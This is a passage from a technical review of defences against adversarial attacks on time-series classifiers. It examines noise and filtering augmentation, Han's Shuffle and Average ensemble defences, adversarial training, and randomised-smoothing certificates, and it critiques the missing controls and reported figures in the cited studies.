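For a standardised series, $R_x(0)$ is 1, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises it to 1.09. If the correlation was 0.90 at a lag of 5 and 0.45 at a lag of 50, dividing by the new value at lag zero gives 0.83 and 0.41, and the ratio between them stays the same. A network can therefore still use the relationships between distant parts of the series, even though the noise has made individual values unreliable. A Gaussian filter makes neighbouring points more alike, so it changes the autocorrelation mainly at short lags and also preserves the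 broad shape.

Li and colleagues looked for evidence that undefended networks rely more on local detail in a preliminary experiment with InceptionTime on all 128 datasets. They added a correlation term to the attack, weighted towards lags beyond a midpoint, and tried ten random midpoints per dataset. As the midpoint moved towards longer lags, the attack gradually became less successful relative to the best result on the same dataset. This fits the account, but the evidence is indirect because the extra term changes how the attack searches as well as which frequencies it uses.

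Results on the defended networks provide a more direct test. If filtering works by removing fast perturbations, it should hurt the FFT attack more than plain SWAP. Li and colleagues point to TS2Vec, where the FFT attack fell just below SWAP once the filter was in place (52.4% against 52.5%), but this difference is too small to support any conclusion without repeated runs. The FFT attack's lead over SWAP also shrank on MACNN, from 1.4 points to 0.5, but grew slightly on the other three networks. Averaged over the five networks, its successful perturbations were about 38% shorter than those of SWAP without the filter and about 33% shorter with it.

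This is less surprising given that the attack computes its gradient through the filter. The experiment shows that filtering somewhat lowers attack success rates, but it gives little evidence that filtering does so by removing fast perturbations.

Models of some signals are also vulnerable at low frequencies. The dissertation *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* reports that models of brain recordings (EEG) remain highly sensitive to perturbations in the delta band, the slow waves below about 4 Hz, even under strict limits on which frequencies may change. For heart recordings (ECG), protecting the 5–20 Hz band, which contains the sharp spike of each beat, significantly improved robustness. A short filter would barely weaken perturbations in the delta band. At 250 measurements per second, a 2 Hz wave takes 125 points to complete a cycle, and about 99% of it would pass through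 the ten-point filter in Han.

### Why noise prepares a network poorly for an attack

Noise training gives limited protection because an attack can shift a classifier's score much more than larger random noise does. Suppose a classifier adds up the 300 points of a series, multiplies the sum by a weight $w$ and compares this score with a threshold. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier comparison with jitter, an attack that adds 0.1 to every point shifts the score by 30$w$, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shifts it by about 5.2$w$ (one standard deviation).

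The attack therefore moves the score as far as a noise draw almost six standard deviations out. Noise moves the score that far in the harmful direction about once in 260 million draws. A network trained for 1,000 passes over 500 series receives half a million noisy copies, so it will almost certainly never train on one as damaging as the attack.

If a series has a score 15$w$ on the correct side of the threshold, noise pushes it across about once in 500 draws, so training does little to move it further away. An attacker with a limit of 0.1 can push it across every time, though the margin withstands any attack with a limit below 0.05. If real networks behave similarly, noise should stop the weaker attacks and force others to make larger changes, but most should still succeed. This roughly matches the results above.

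Adding more noise is not a good solution. The noise would need a standard deviation of 1.73 at every point for one standard deviation of its effect on the score to match the shift caused by the attack. That is well above the standardised signal's own standard deviation of 1.

Noise can also push training towards weights that make no difference to the attacker. If each point has its own weight $w_t$, the largest shift from an attack and the typical shift from noise are

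$$\text{attack: } \epsilon \sum_t |w_t| \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } \sigma \sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

A second classifier could use only three points, each with a weight of 100$w$. If the two classes differ by the same amount at every point, this classifier separates them as well on clean data as the one above. Noise shifts its score by about 52$w$, ten times as much as it shifts the score of the 300-point classifier, so training on noisy data strongly favours spreading the weight over all 300 points. But the attack shifts both scores by exactly 30$w$, so this training makes the classifier far more tolerant of noise without making it more robust to attack.

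A neural network is not linear, and noise may flatten its response around each training series in ways this example leaves out. Still, the example implies that training on changes in harmful directions should protect a network far more than training on changes of the same size in random directions, and experiments can test this.

### Random signs and gradient signs

Sarkar, Sunder Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *Improving Robustness of time series classifier with Neural ODE guided gradient based data augmentation*, a retitled version of their paper on ODE-guided augmentation, made this comparison with a ResNet on eight UCR datasets. In two of their methods, the altered copy of a training series is

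$$X'_t = X_t + s_t \cdot \min\left(\left|\frac{dX}{dt}\right|,\; 0.33\right)$$

A small neural network estimates the slope, and the cap of 0.33 applies to series with a range of about 6. With gradient signs, $s_t$ follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. With random signs, $s_t$ is randomly +1 or −1, which makes the method similar to jitter. The augmentation is not applied at prediction, so any gain must come from the learned weights.

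Three further methods also do not use the classifier. Two move each point up or down according to the slope of the series, and the third alters the weaker frequency components while keeping the strongest, which hold about 90% of the signal's energy. The table gives accuracy on the attacked series for the CricketX dataset and averaged over all eight datasets.

| Altered copies in training | CricketX, FGSM | CricketX, BIM | Average, FGSM | Average, BIM |
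|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 11.2% |
| Slope, capped at 0.33 | 44.4% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| Direction of slope, random size | 48.0% | 38.7% | 31.9% | 20.6% |
| Weaker frequencies | 46.7% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 19.0% |
| Random signs | 41.5% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 22.5% |
| Gradient signs | 72.3% | 72.1% | 57.2% | 45.0% |

Under both attacks, random signs produced on average a third of the gain that gradient signs did. Gradient signs did better on all eight datasets. Under FGSM, the gap was smallest on CricketZ, where random signs reached 34.9% and gradient signs 42.8%. Random signs did unusually well on UWaveGestureLibrary_X, a set of accelerometer recordings of hand gestures, where they reached 56.5% under FGSM and 34.1% under BIM. That was well above the slope-based methods, at about 46% and 21%, but below gradient signs, at 71.2% and 55.1%.

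These results agree with the linear example, but the test has a serious flaw. Sarkar and colleagues used adversarial series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published for the UCR archive, rather than attacking the networks they had trained themselves. They took the undefended accuracies from the same source. The published perturbations came from attacks on the original ResNet, so the first row of the table shows a white-box attack, while every other row shows a transfer attack, in which the perturbation was made for a different network.

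Transferred perturbations may well be weaker against a network with new weights, so retraining the same ResNet on unaltered data from a new random start might already have raised accuracy on the stored series. The paper includes no such control. The four methods that don't use the classifier alter the series in quite different ways, yet their accuracies under FGSM all fall between 29% and 33%, which is suspicious. One possible explanation is that much of their gain comes from retraining and little from the augmentation.

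Retraining alone is unlikely to explain the 57% for gradient signs, since the other networks were retrained too. But gradient-sign copies resemble the stored FGSM series, because both take their directions from the gradient of a ResNet with the same design. The network may have learned to cope with that kind of perturbation while remaining vulnerable to new kinds. On CricketX, BIM cut the undefended ResNet's accuracy much further than FGSM did, but after gradient-sign training the two attacks gave almost the same result. With two further additions to the training, accuracy was higher under BIM (76.4%) than under FGSM (75.9%). An iterated attack that computed its gradients on the new network would probably have lowered accuracy further.

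### Tests that attack the defended network

A 2020 benchmark of defences avoided this problem by attacking each defended network directly. The task was to recognise which of 20 characters a person was writing from recordings of their pen movements. Each of the 2,858 recordings has 206 time steps and three channels, two for the pen's position and one for the force on its tip. The attacks included PGD with ten random starts of 100 steps each, and FGSM with 100 random starts, keeping the most damaging result for each series.

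The worst of these attacks reduced a conventionally trained network's accuracy almost to zero. Adversarial training gave substantial protection against both white-box and black-box attacks, with perturbation limits of up to 0.3 on standardised data. TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's predictions for a clean series and its attacked version, did too. These results support training on harmful directions more strongly than the stored series can, although the main results cover only one dataset.

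The benchmark also tested denoising steps inside the network, a method related to Gaussian filtering. Each step replaces a value with a weighted average of other values, giving more weight to similar ones. With conventional training, denoising made the network less robust and lowered its accuracy on untouched data from 98.2% to 97.4%. It also did slight harm when combined with adversarial training, and improved robustness only with TRADES. These results don't contradict the gains that Li and colleagues found, because the denoising was applied to internal values rather than the input, but they show that averaging away small variations is not a reliable defence by itself.

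One of the benchmark's attacks, random noise, tried 100 random perturbations on each series and kept the most damaging. The benchmark included it as a trivial baseline because it is weak. In the linear example, the best of 100 random-sign perturbations of size 0.1 would shift the score by only about 4$w$, compared with 30$w$ for the attack that uses the gradient. Random changes, whether made by the attacker or the defender, are a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

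### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work provides more evidence on training with adversarial perturbations than on random augmentation. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studied a convolutional network that helps align a crystal collimator, a device that uses a bent crystal to steer stray particles out of an accelerator's beam. The network was trained on clean data, then on PGD examples computed against its current weights. This raised robust accuracy by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on the size of the attack, and clean accuracy by 0.4%. In this application, the two-stage procedure worked better than adversarial training from the start. Clean accuracy may have risen because training data was scarce and the attacked copies served as extra examples. The experiment did not compare PGD examples with random noise of the same size, so it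 does not show how much of the benefit depended on the direction of the perturbations.

*Adversarial Robustness in Time Series Classification* (Alam, 2026), a conference poster presented that July, benchmarks several network architectures and covers curriculum training, in which training examples usually become harder over time. Its title does not mention augmentation defences.

Han does not show whether any of the study's five augmentations makes attacks fail on its own, although the study lists empirical proof of their effectiveness among its contributions. For each augmentation alone, it reports only accuracy on untouched data, a related score called F1, and training time. It gives robust accuracy for two defences that combine the augmentations, but those figures don't isolate each one's contribution.

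As far as the literature of 2025 and 2026 shows, no one has published robust accuracy for jitter at random points, random zeroing or segment zeroing used alone in time-series classification. The study by Li and colleagues is still the main evidence on white noise and Gaussian filtering. The missing figures would have taken fairly little extra work to obtain. One of the combined defences in Han already requires a separately trained network for each of the five augmentations, so attacking those networks one at a time would have been enough.

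## Does it help to mix augmentations or to average several models?

Han reports robust accuracy for two ways of combining the five augmentations. The Shuffle Defence trains one network and keeps changing the augmentation applied to its input. The Average Defence trains six networks and averages their outputs. The Average Defence had much higher robust accuracy than the Shuffle Defence, and it usually beat adversarial training too. However, Han did not test an average of six networks without augmentation, so some or most of the gain may come from using six networks.

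### How the two defences work

The Shuffle Defence places its augmentation layer in front of a single network:

1. The layer randomly picks one of six options: jitter, Gaussian noise, random zeroing, segment zeroing, Gaussian filtering or no change.
2. It applies that option to the series, and the network classifies the result.
3. During training, the network updates its weights, and the layer picks again for the next pass.
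4. At prediction, the layer makes one more random pick, and the network's output on that version of the series is the answer.

Training ran for 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data), so each option was used in about 167 of them. The same network had to learn to classify intact series, heavily smoothed ones and ones with half their points missing.

The constant changes are meant to stop an attacker from following the gradient. An FGSM attacker computes the gradient once, under one option, and the prediction has only a one in six chance of using the same option. A 1,000-step attack computes the gradient under each option about 167 times, so its perturbation can adapt to all six. The results are consistent with this explanation, since the Shuffle Defence has its highest robust accuracy against FGSM on both networks.

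The Average Defence makes no random choice between augmentations:

1. Five networks with the same design each train behind a different augmentation, and a sixth trains on unaltered series.
2. At prediction, all six networks process the same series.
3. The defence averages their outputs and returns the label with the highest average.

For example, six networks might give a GunPoint series probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for "gun". The average is 0.6, so the combined prediction is "gun", even though two of the probabilities are below 0.5.

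### Robust accuracy on two networks

Han tested both defences with InceptionTime on the full UCR archive and with ResNet18 on two datasets from each of the archive's categories. All six attacks could change each point by at most 0.1. The baselines were adversarial training with 40 PGD steps and defensive distillation, which trains a network on an earlier network's probabilities after a "temperature" setting has made them less extreme. The table gives robust accuracy.

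| Network and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation | Shuffle Defence | Average Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime, FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| InceptionTime, BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 48.3% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| InceptionTime, GM | 47.8% | 55.6% | 57.9% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| InceptionTime, SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| InceptionTime, PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 45.7% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
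| InceptionTime, C&W | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.1% | 53.2% | 57.2% |
| ResNet18, FGSM | 50.0% | 64.8% | 51.9% | 59.1% | 68.4% |
| ResNet18, BIM | 49.2% | 64.2% | 45.8% | 55.3% | 66.7% |
| ResNet18, GM | 49.1% | 64.1% | 46.7% | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| ResNet18, SWAP | 59.2% | 73.6% | 65.2% | 57.8% | 81.3% |
| ResNet18, PGD | 49.5% | 64.3% | 46.0% | 48.1% | 66.8% |
| ResNet18, C&W | 48.9% | 63.8% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 66.3% |

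The Average Defence has the highest figure in ten of the twelve rows. The two exceptions are on InceptionTime, where it is 3.4 points below adversarial training under BIM and 1.8 points below distillation under GM. Its lead over distillation under SWAP and C&W is only 0.1 points, effectively a tie.

The Average Defence's lead over adversarial training on InceptionTime is also uncertain. BIM and PGD are almost the same attack in these experiments, yet the Average Defence is 2.1 points ahead under PGD and 3.4 points behind under BIM. Averaged over the two attacks, adversarial training scores 55.8% and the Average Defence 55.1%. The adversarially trained network's score differs by 3.9 points between BIM and PGD, so a difference of two or three points in this part of the table means little.

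The results are more consistent for ResNet18, where the Average Defence beats adversarial training under all six attacks, by 2.4 to 7.7 points. However, the Average Defence uses six networks while adversarial training uses one, and the attack used in the adversarial training may have been too weak.

The Shuffle Defence does better than adversarial training against four of the six attacks on InceptionTime, but worse against all six on ResNet18. On ResNet18 it also scores 1.2 to 1.4 points below the undefended network under SWAP, PGD and C&W, a gap too small to show that shuffling does harm. The defence's scores under BIM and PGD differ by 7.2 points on ResNet18, while in every other column they differ by at most 0.3. A random defence should give less repeatable results, but Han describes repeated measurements only for performance on untouched data. The Shuffle Defence also classifies only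 about 62% of untouched series correctly, which limits how accurate it can be under attack.

The attack settings may make some of the defences look stronger than they are. Han set SWAP to aim for a gap of just 0.02 between the two highest raw class scores, and in a randomised defence a fresh draw of noise could easily reverse such a small lead. The C&W attack may also not have been running at full strength. Han cites Carlini and Wagner's work as an example of a successful attack on distillation, but distillation raised InceptionTime's robust accuracy against C&W from 44.6% to 57.1%.

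### What averaging guarantees

Han gives a short proof that the Average Defence should be more accurate than its members are on average. It starts from variance, which here means how much a network's output for a given series would vary if one trained the network again with different random numbers. For $N$ networks with outputs $h_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_j)\Big)$$

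The covariance terms measure how far the networks' outputs rise and fall together. If all networks have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big)$$

Averaging six uncorrelated networks reduces the variance to a sixth of $\sigma^2$. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance falls to 58% of $\sigma^2$. At 0.9 it falls only to 92%, and at 1 it does not fall at all. The six networks in the Average Defence share their design and training data but use different augmentations, so Han argues that they are related but not identical and that averaging must reduce the variance.

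The next step concerns bias, the gap between a network's expected output and the correct one. The bias of the average equals the average of the biases. Han then uses a standard formula:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} + \text{Irreducible error}$$

Averaging lowers the variance without raising the other two terms, so the error falls below the members' average error.

This argument is sound for squared error. In fact, a stronger result holds for every single series, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. If $y$ is the correct output, then

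$$(\bar h - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2$$

The last term measures how much the networks disagree, and it can't be negative. In the GunPoint example, if "gun" is correct ($y = 1$), the six networks have an average squared error of 0.247 and a disagreement of 0.087. The difference, 0.160, is the squared error of their average output, 0.6.

But Han's conclusion is about classification accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong. Wood and colleagues point out that this kind of error does not split into a sum of bias, variance and irreducible error. Suppose four of six networks give the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.55 and the other two give it 0.1. Those four are right, but the average across all six is 0.4, so the ensemble is wrong. Its squared error is still only 0.36, compared with an average of 0.405 for the individual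 networks.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, note that a majority vote can also do worse than its members, making up to twice as many errors as they do on average. For example, if 51% of the members are wrong on 40 of 100 series and nobody is wrong on the other 60, the members' average error is 20.4% but the vote's error is 40%. Theisen and colleagues prove that voting can't do worse than the members' average if the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that correct majorities are at least as common as wrong ones, both overall and among close votes.

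They found that competence held across a range of ordinary tasks, with both images and text. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) restates the result and describes simple cases where the condition fails. Adversarial examples could well be another such case. An attacker who stops as soon as the ensemble gives the wrong label will produce many inputs on which a narrow majority of the models is wrong, which is the pattern that competence rules out. The theorem does not apply directly to the Average Defence, which averages outputs instead of counting votes, but the same concern applies.

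Even where the guarantee holds, it compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one. Suppose six networks have unrelated errors and no bias, five with a variance of 1 and the sixth with a variance of 0.05. Their average variance is 0.84, and averaging their outputs reduces it to 0.14, but the sixth network alone would give 0.05. The Average Defence beat its best member on untouched data, but Han gives no robust accuracies for the five augmented members, so readers can't check whether it also did so under attack.

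Han tests the proof on only six series from the CricketX dataset, comparing the variance and bias of the ensemble's outputs with the members' averages. The ensemble's variance is lower, as the algebra guarantees when the networks disagree, but this is little evidence of better accuracy and no evidence of robustness to attacks.

For robustness under attack, Han relies on *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, in which Deng and Mu (2023) prove that an ensemble can make fewer errors than a single network. Their theorem covers an average of two multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without convolutions. It applies to pairs of similar examples with different labels and assumes limits on the networks' weights and on how sharply the loss curves. Deng and Mu justify the limit on curvature by noting that adversarial training and similar methods tend to reduce curvature.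 The Average Defence uses six convolutional networks and no adversarial training, so the theorem does not cover it. Deng and Mu also warn that results about an ensemble's average member do not easily extend to a comparison with a single network.

### The missing control

Averaging several networks can make them harder to attack, even without augmentation. To a first approximation, an attack shifts a network's score by the perturbation limit times the sum of the absolute values of the score's gradient entries. When six networks are averaged, their gradients are averaged too. If the six gradients have the same size at each point but unrelated signs, they partly cancel, and an attack within the same limit shifts the averaged score only about 31% as far as it would shift one network's score. If all six gradients point the same way, averaging gives no protection.

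Real networks probably fall in between, since adversarial examples often transfer from one to another. The argument applies to any networks that differ, even if they are trained without augmentation, and different random starting weights may be enough.

The natural control is therefore an average of six networks trained on unaltered series from different starting weights and attacked in the same way as the Average Defence. On ResNet18, the Average Defence raised robust accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 66.8%. The closer the control came to 66.8%, the less of that gain would depend on the augmentations. A second control, an average of six networks that all use the same augmentation, would show whether it matters that the augmentations differ.

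Han does not say whether "InceptionTime" in the experiments means a single Inception network or an average of several. *InceptionTime* (2019), which introduced the model, defines it as an average of five networks with different starting weights, because the accuracy of a single one varied a lot between training runs. Averaging more than five did not significantly improve ordinary accuracy.

If InceptionTime here means an ensemble of five networks, the undefended model already averages, and the Average Defence contains thirty networks. Plain averaging would then add less. Under PGD, the Average Defence gained 17.3 points on ResNet18, which has no built-in averaging, and 12.2 points on InceptionTime. This would fit with averaging itself providing part of the protection, but the two networks were tested on different sets of data, so the difference could have other explanations.

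### Plain and augmented ensembles in other studies

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran a version of this control for ordinary accuracy in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles for Time Series Classification*. They trained ten ResNets from different starting weights and averaged their predictions. The average was significantly more accurate than the individual networks across 85 UCR datasets. Averaging sixty networks of six designs was not significantly better than averaging ResNets alone, probably because three of the designs were poor. Averaging only the three best designs did beat the ResNets.

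In *Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification with Deep Learning models*, Pialla, Devanne and colleagues (2022) ranked three classifiers by accuracy on each UCR dataset, with 1 as the best rank. The average rank was 2.57 for a single Inception network, 1.77 for the standard average of five plain networks, and 1.66 for an average of Inception networks that each used a different augmentation. Varying the augmentation gave a statistically significant improvement, but most of the improvement over the single network came from averaging. Ranks do not show how large the differences in accuracy were, and the study did not test the classifiers against attacks.

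Pialla and colleagues also trained single networks on several augmentations at once, much as the Shuffle Defence does. A mixture of scaling and window warping (stretching or compressing part of the series) made one Inception network about as accurate as the standard average of five. Adding two more augmentations removed most of the benefit. Which augmentations are used seems to matter more than how many, and the Shuffle Defence includes all of Han's augmentations regardless of how well each one works.

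The closest test that used adversarial attacks comes from image classification. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) trained networks with and without Gaussian noise and averaged ten of each kind. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks on each ensemble used the average gradient of its ten networks.

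| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 79.8% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten plain networks, averaged | 84.5% | 33.0% | 68.3% |
| One network trained with noise | 71.6% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| Ten networks trained with noise, averaged | 76.9% | 47.1% | 72.8% |

Under FGSM, averaging alone added 15 points, noise alone added 12, and the two together added 29. Under BIM, averaging alone added 56 points, and including noise raised the gain to only 61. If time-series networks behave similarly, much of the Average Defence's gain would come from averaging.

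The BIM figures for the ensembles are almost certainly too high. When Strauss and colleagues computed the gradient from one of the ten plain networks, the ensemble's accuracy under BIM fell further, to 52.3%. An attacker who uses all ten networks should do at least as well as one who uses only one, so the attack on all ten must have missed effective perturbations. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the gradients of different networks push the perturbation in different directions and block each other.

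Under FGSM, the choice of gradient had the opposite effect. The plain ensemble kept 45.4% accuracy when the attacker used one network's gradient and 33.0% when the attacker used all ten. This 12-point gap is about as large as the Average Defence's gain on InceptionTime under PGD. Han does not explain how the attacks on the Average Defence computed their gradients. If they used only one of the six networks, or let the six gradients interfere with each other, the robust accuracies in the table above are too high.

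Averaging can improve adversarial training too. On CIFAR-10, Strauss and colleagues averaged ten adversarially trained networks, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and raised accuracy from 17.8% to 50.1% under FGSM and from 31.1% to 70.2% under BIM. The Average Defence leads a single adversarially trained ResNet18 by 2.5 points under PGD, but that lead might disappear against an average of several such networks, although training them would take much more computation.

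Research on images gives better evidence that a variety of alterations helps. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence much like the Average Defence, with a separate network for each of 72 image transformations on handwritten digits and 22 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. It compares ensembles that used many kinds of transformation with ensembles that used only rotations or only shifts. The varied ensembles made the fewest errors in most cases, and their advantage was clearest on CIFAR-100. But these comparisons did not include an ensemble of plain networks.

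The protection was also weaker against better-informed attackers. When the attacker did not know about the defence, the best ensemble lowered the error rate on handwritten digits by up to 96% compared with the undefended model. When Meng and colleagues ran FGSM against the ensemble itself, its error rate was generally 10% to 20% lower than the undefended model's, with no improvement on one set of adversarial examples.

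Other work on images has found the same weakness in combined defences. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker who took the defence into account could use small perturbations to defeat all three of the defences they examined, which combined several weaker ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a later defence that trained an ensemble's models to differ from one another, and found that it was not robust either.

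No independent group appears to have replicated the Shuffle Defence or the Average Defence, or to have compared plain and augmented ensembles on attacked time series. Han's code is public, and the missing control, an ensemble of six plain networks, would require training only five more networks per dataset because the Average Defence already includes one.

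## Can noise and masking give a provable guarantee?

A defence that survives six attacks may still fail against a seventh. Gaussian noise can guarantee that no attack changes the predicted label within a limited distance of the original series, if the classifier labels many noisy copies of the series and returns the most common label. This method, called randomised smoothing, smooths the classifier's decisions, not the series. For time series, the guaranteed distance is often too short to cover a change of 0.1 at every point. Masking, which sets some points to zero, gives no guarantee of its own but can change the distance that the noise guarantees.

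### How a vote produces a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the method in three steps:

1. Train a network $f$ on series with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. To classify a series $x$, add new noise to it many times and run every noisy copy through $f$.
3. Return the label with the most votes, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.

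The vote estimates the output of a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give under the noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same label to every series within a Euclidean distance $R$ of $x$:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

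The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The certified radius, $R$, is larger when there is more noise and when the vote is more one-sided.

With two classes, the proof is short. An attack $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ without changing its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap. The worst possible $f$ has a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all its errors on the side towards which the attack moves the cloud. Even then, the top label keeps a probability of

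$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof assumes nothing about $f$, and no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

The guarantee is consistent with the limited protection that noise gave in the attack tests. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up 300 points, a series scored 15$w$ on the correct side of the threshold, and noise at $\sigma$ = 0.3 pushed about one copy in 500 across it. The formula gives this series a radius of 0.87, which is its distance from the threshold and the size of an attack that shifts every point by 0.05. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing never changes a linear classifier's labels, so here the vote only measures robustness that the classifier already had. A neural network's boundary is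 curved, so voting can also change its labels.

The guarantee depends on adding noise at prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that an earlier defence used noise only in training and later proved ineffective. Han's Shuffle Defence does apply noise at prediction, but the theorem does not cover it because the defence makes a single random pass instead of taking a vote over several, and five of its six options are not Gaussian noise.

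### How far the guarantee reaches

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the network gives the top label to 90% of noisy copies and the other label to 10%. The certified radius is 0.2 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.51. In a series of 166 points, a change of ±0.1 at every point has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √166, or 1.29, so the guarantee does not cover it. A perturbation of length 0.51, spread evenly across the series, changes each point by 0.04.

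In practice the radius is even smaller, because the classifier estimates $p_A$ from a limited number of copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the top label, the true probability could be as low as about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to about 0.45.

Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, so the radius can't exceed 2.46$\sigma$. At $\sigma$ = 0.4 the radius is at most 0.99, short of 1.29. Reaching 1.29 would take more noise, or about 10,800 copies that all get the same label. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image.

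*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the main test on time series. It covers six UCR datasets and three networks, with 1,000 noisy copies per series. The table shows the average certified radius for InceptionTime trained with noise alone, with accuracy in brackets. The second column gives the Euclidean length of a ±0.1 change at every point.

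| Dataset | ±0.1 at every point | $\sigma$ = 0.1 | $\sigma$ = 0.4 | $\sigma$ = 0.8 | $\sigma$ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticControl (60 points) | 0.77 | 0.25 (99.7%) | 0.90 (99.7%) | 1.25 (100%) | 1.18 (98.7%) |
| CBF (128 points) | 1.13 | 0.25 (99.9%) | 0.98 (100%) | 1.58 (99.7%) | 2.05 (93.1%) |
| ChlorineConcentration (166 points) | 1.29 | 0.14 (82.1%) | 0.24 (59.5%) | 0.82 (56.1%) | 3.23 (54.8%) |
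| CricketX (300 points) | 1.73 | 0.23 (82.3%) | 0.81 (83.1%) | 1.46 (82.3%) | 2.08 (78.5%) |

On the simulated datasets SyntheticControl and CBF, noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives an average radius well beyond the length of a ±0.1 change, and accuracy stays near 100%. On CricketX, a set of motion recordings in twelve classes, the average radius passes the corresponding length, 1.73, only at $\sigma$ = 1.6, where accuracy is about four points lower than at $\sigma$ = 0.1. A useful guarantee against changes of this size seems possible on some datasets, although an average radius doesn't guarantee that any particular series is safe.

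The exact radii need some caution. Dong and colleagues say they use the formula of Li, Wang and colleagues, which is more conservative than Cohen's. It relies on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For noisy copies of two series, the divergence grows with the squared distance between the series, and running the copies through a network can't increase it. If it is too small to change the winning label, the label is safe. This gives the radius

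$$L = \sup_{\alpha>1}\left[-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\log\left(1-p_A-p_B+2\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_A^{1-\alpha}+p_B^{1-\alpha}\big)\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)\right]^{1/2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the order of the divergence, and the calculation uses whichever value gives the largest radius. In the example with $\sigma$ = 0.4 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $L$ is about 0.41, a fifth less than Cohen's 0.51.

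With 1,000 unanimous copies and an exact 99.9% confidence bound, this formula gives a radius of at most about 2.03$\sigma$. Yet the average radius on CBF at $\sigma$ = 0.1 is 0.248, or 2.48$\sigma$, slightly more than even Cohen's formula allows. The published radii therefore probably come from a less strict calculation than the one the paper describes. They remain useful for comparing methods within the study, but they may overstate the guarantee.

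The averages also can't include misclassified series as zeros. On CricketX at $\sigma$ = 0.1, accuracy is 82.3% and no radius should be much above 0.25, so including them as zeros would give an average of at most about 0.21, but the reported average is 0.230. A classifier's average radius can therefore rise even if it misclassifies more series.

### Adding masks to the noise

A common way to make the vote more one-sided is to average several networks. Dong and colleagues did this with five noise-trained networks that started from different random weights. They also tried to get the same benefit from a single network by masking its input:

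1. During training, add Gaussian noise to each series and set a random 10% of its points to zero, with a new mask each time.
2. After training, draw five masks and keep them fixed for every series.
3. At prediction, make 1,000 noisy copies of the series.
4. Apply each of the five masks to each copy, average the network's five outputs and count the result as one vote.
5. Return the winning label and calculate its certified radius.

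One version zeroes single points (random masks) and the other zeroes segments (continuous masks). Both remove far less of the series than Han's versions do.

Masking added almost nothing to training time. On ChlorineConcentration, InceptionTime took 276.5 (probably seconds, though the study gives no unit) to train with noise alone, 274.5 with random masks and 275.2 with continuous masks, while training five networks took 1338.1. On CricketX, it took 110.2 with noise alone, 111.0 with random masks and 110.2 with continuous masks, while five networks took 530.3. But masking saves no time over five networks at prediction, since five masks with 1,000 noisy copies each also require 5,000 passes per series.

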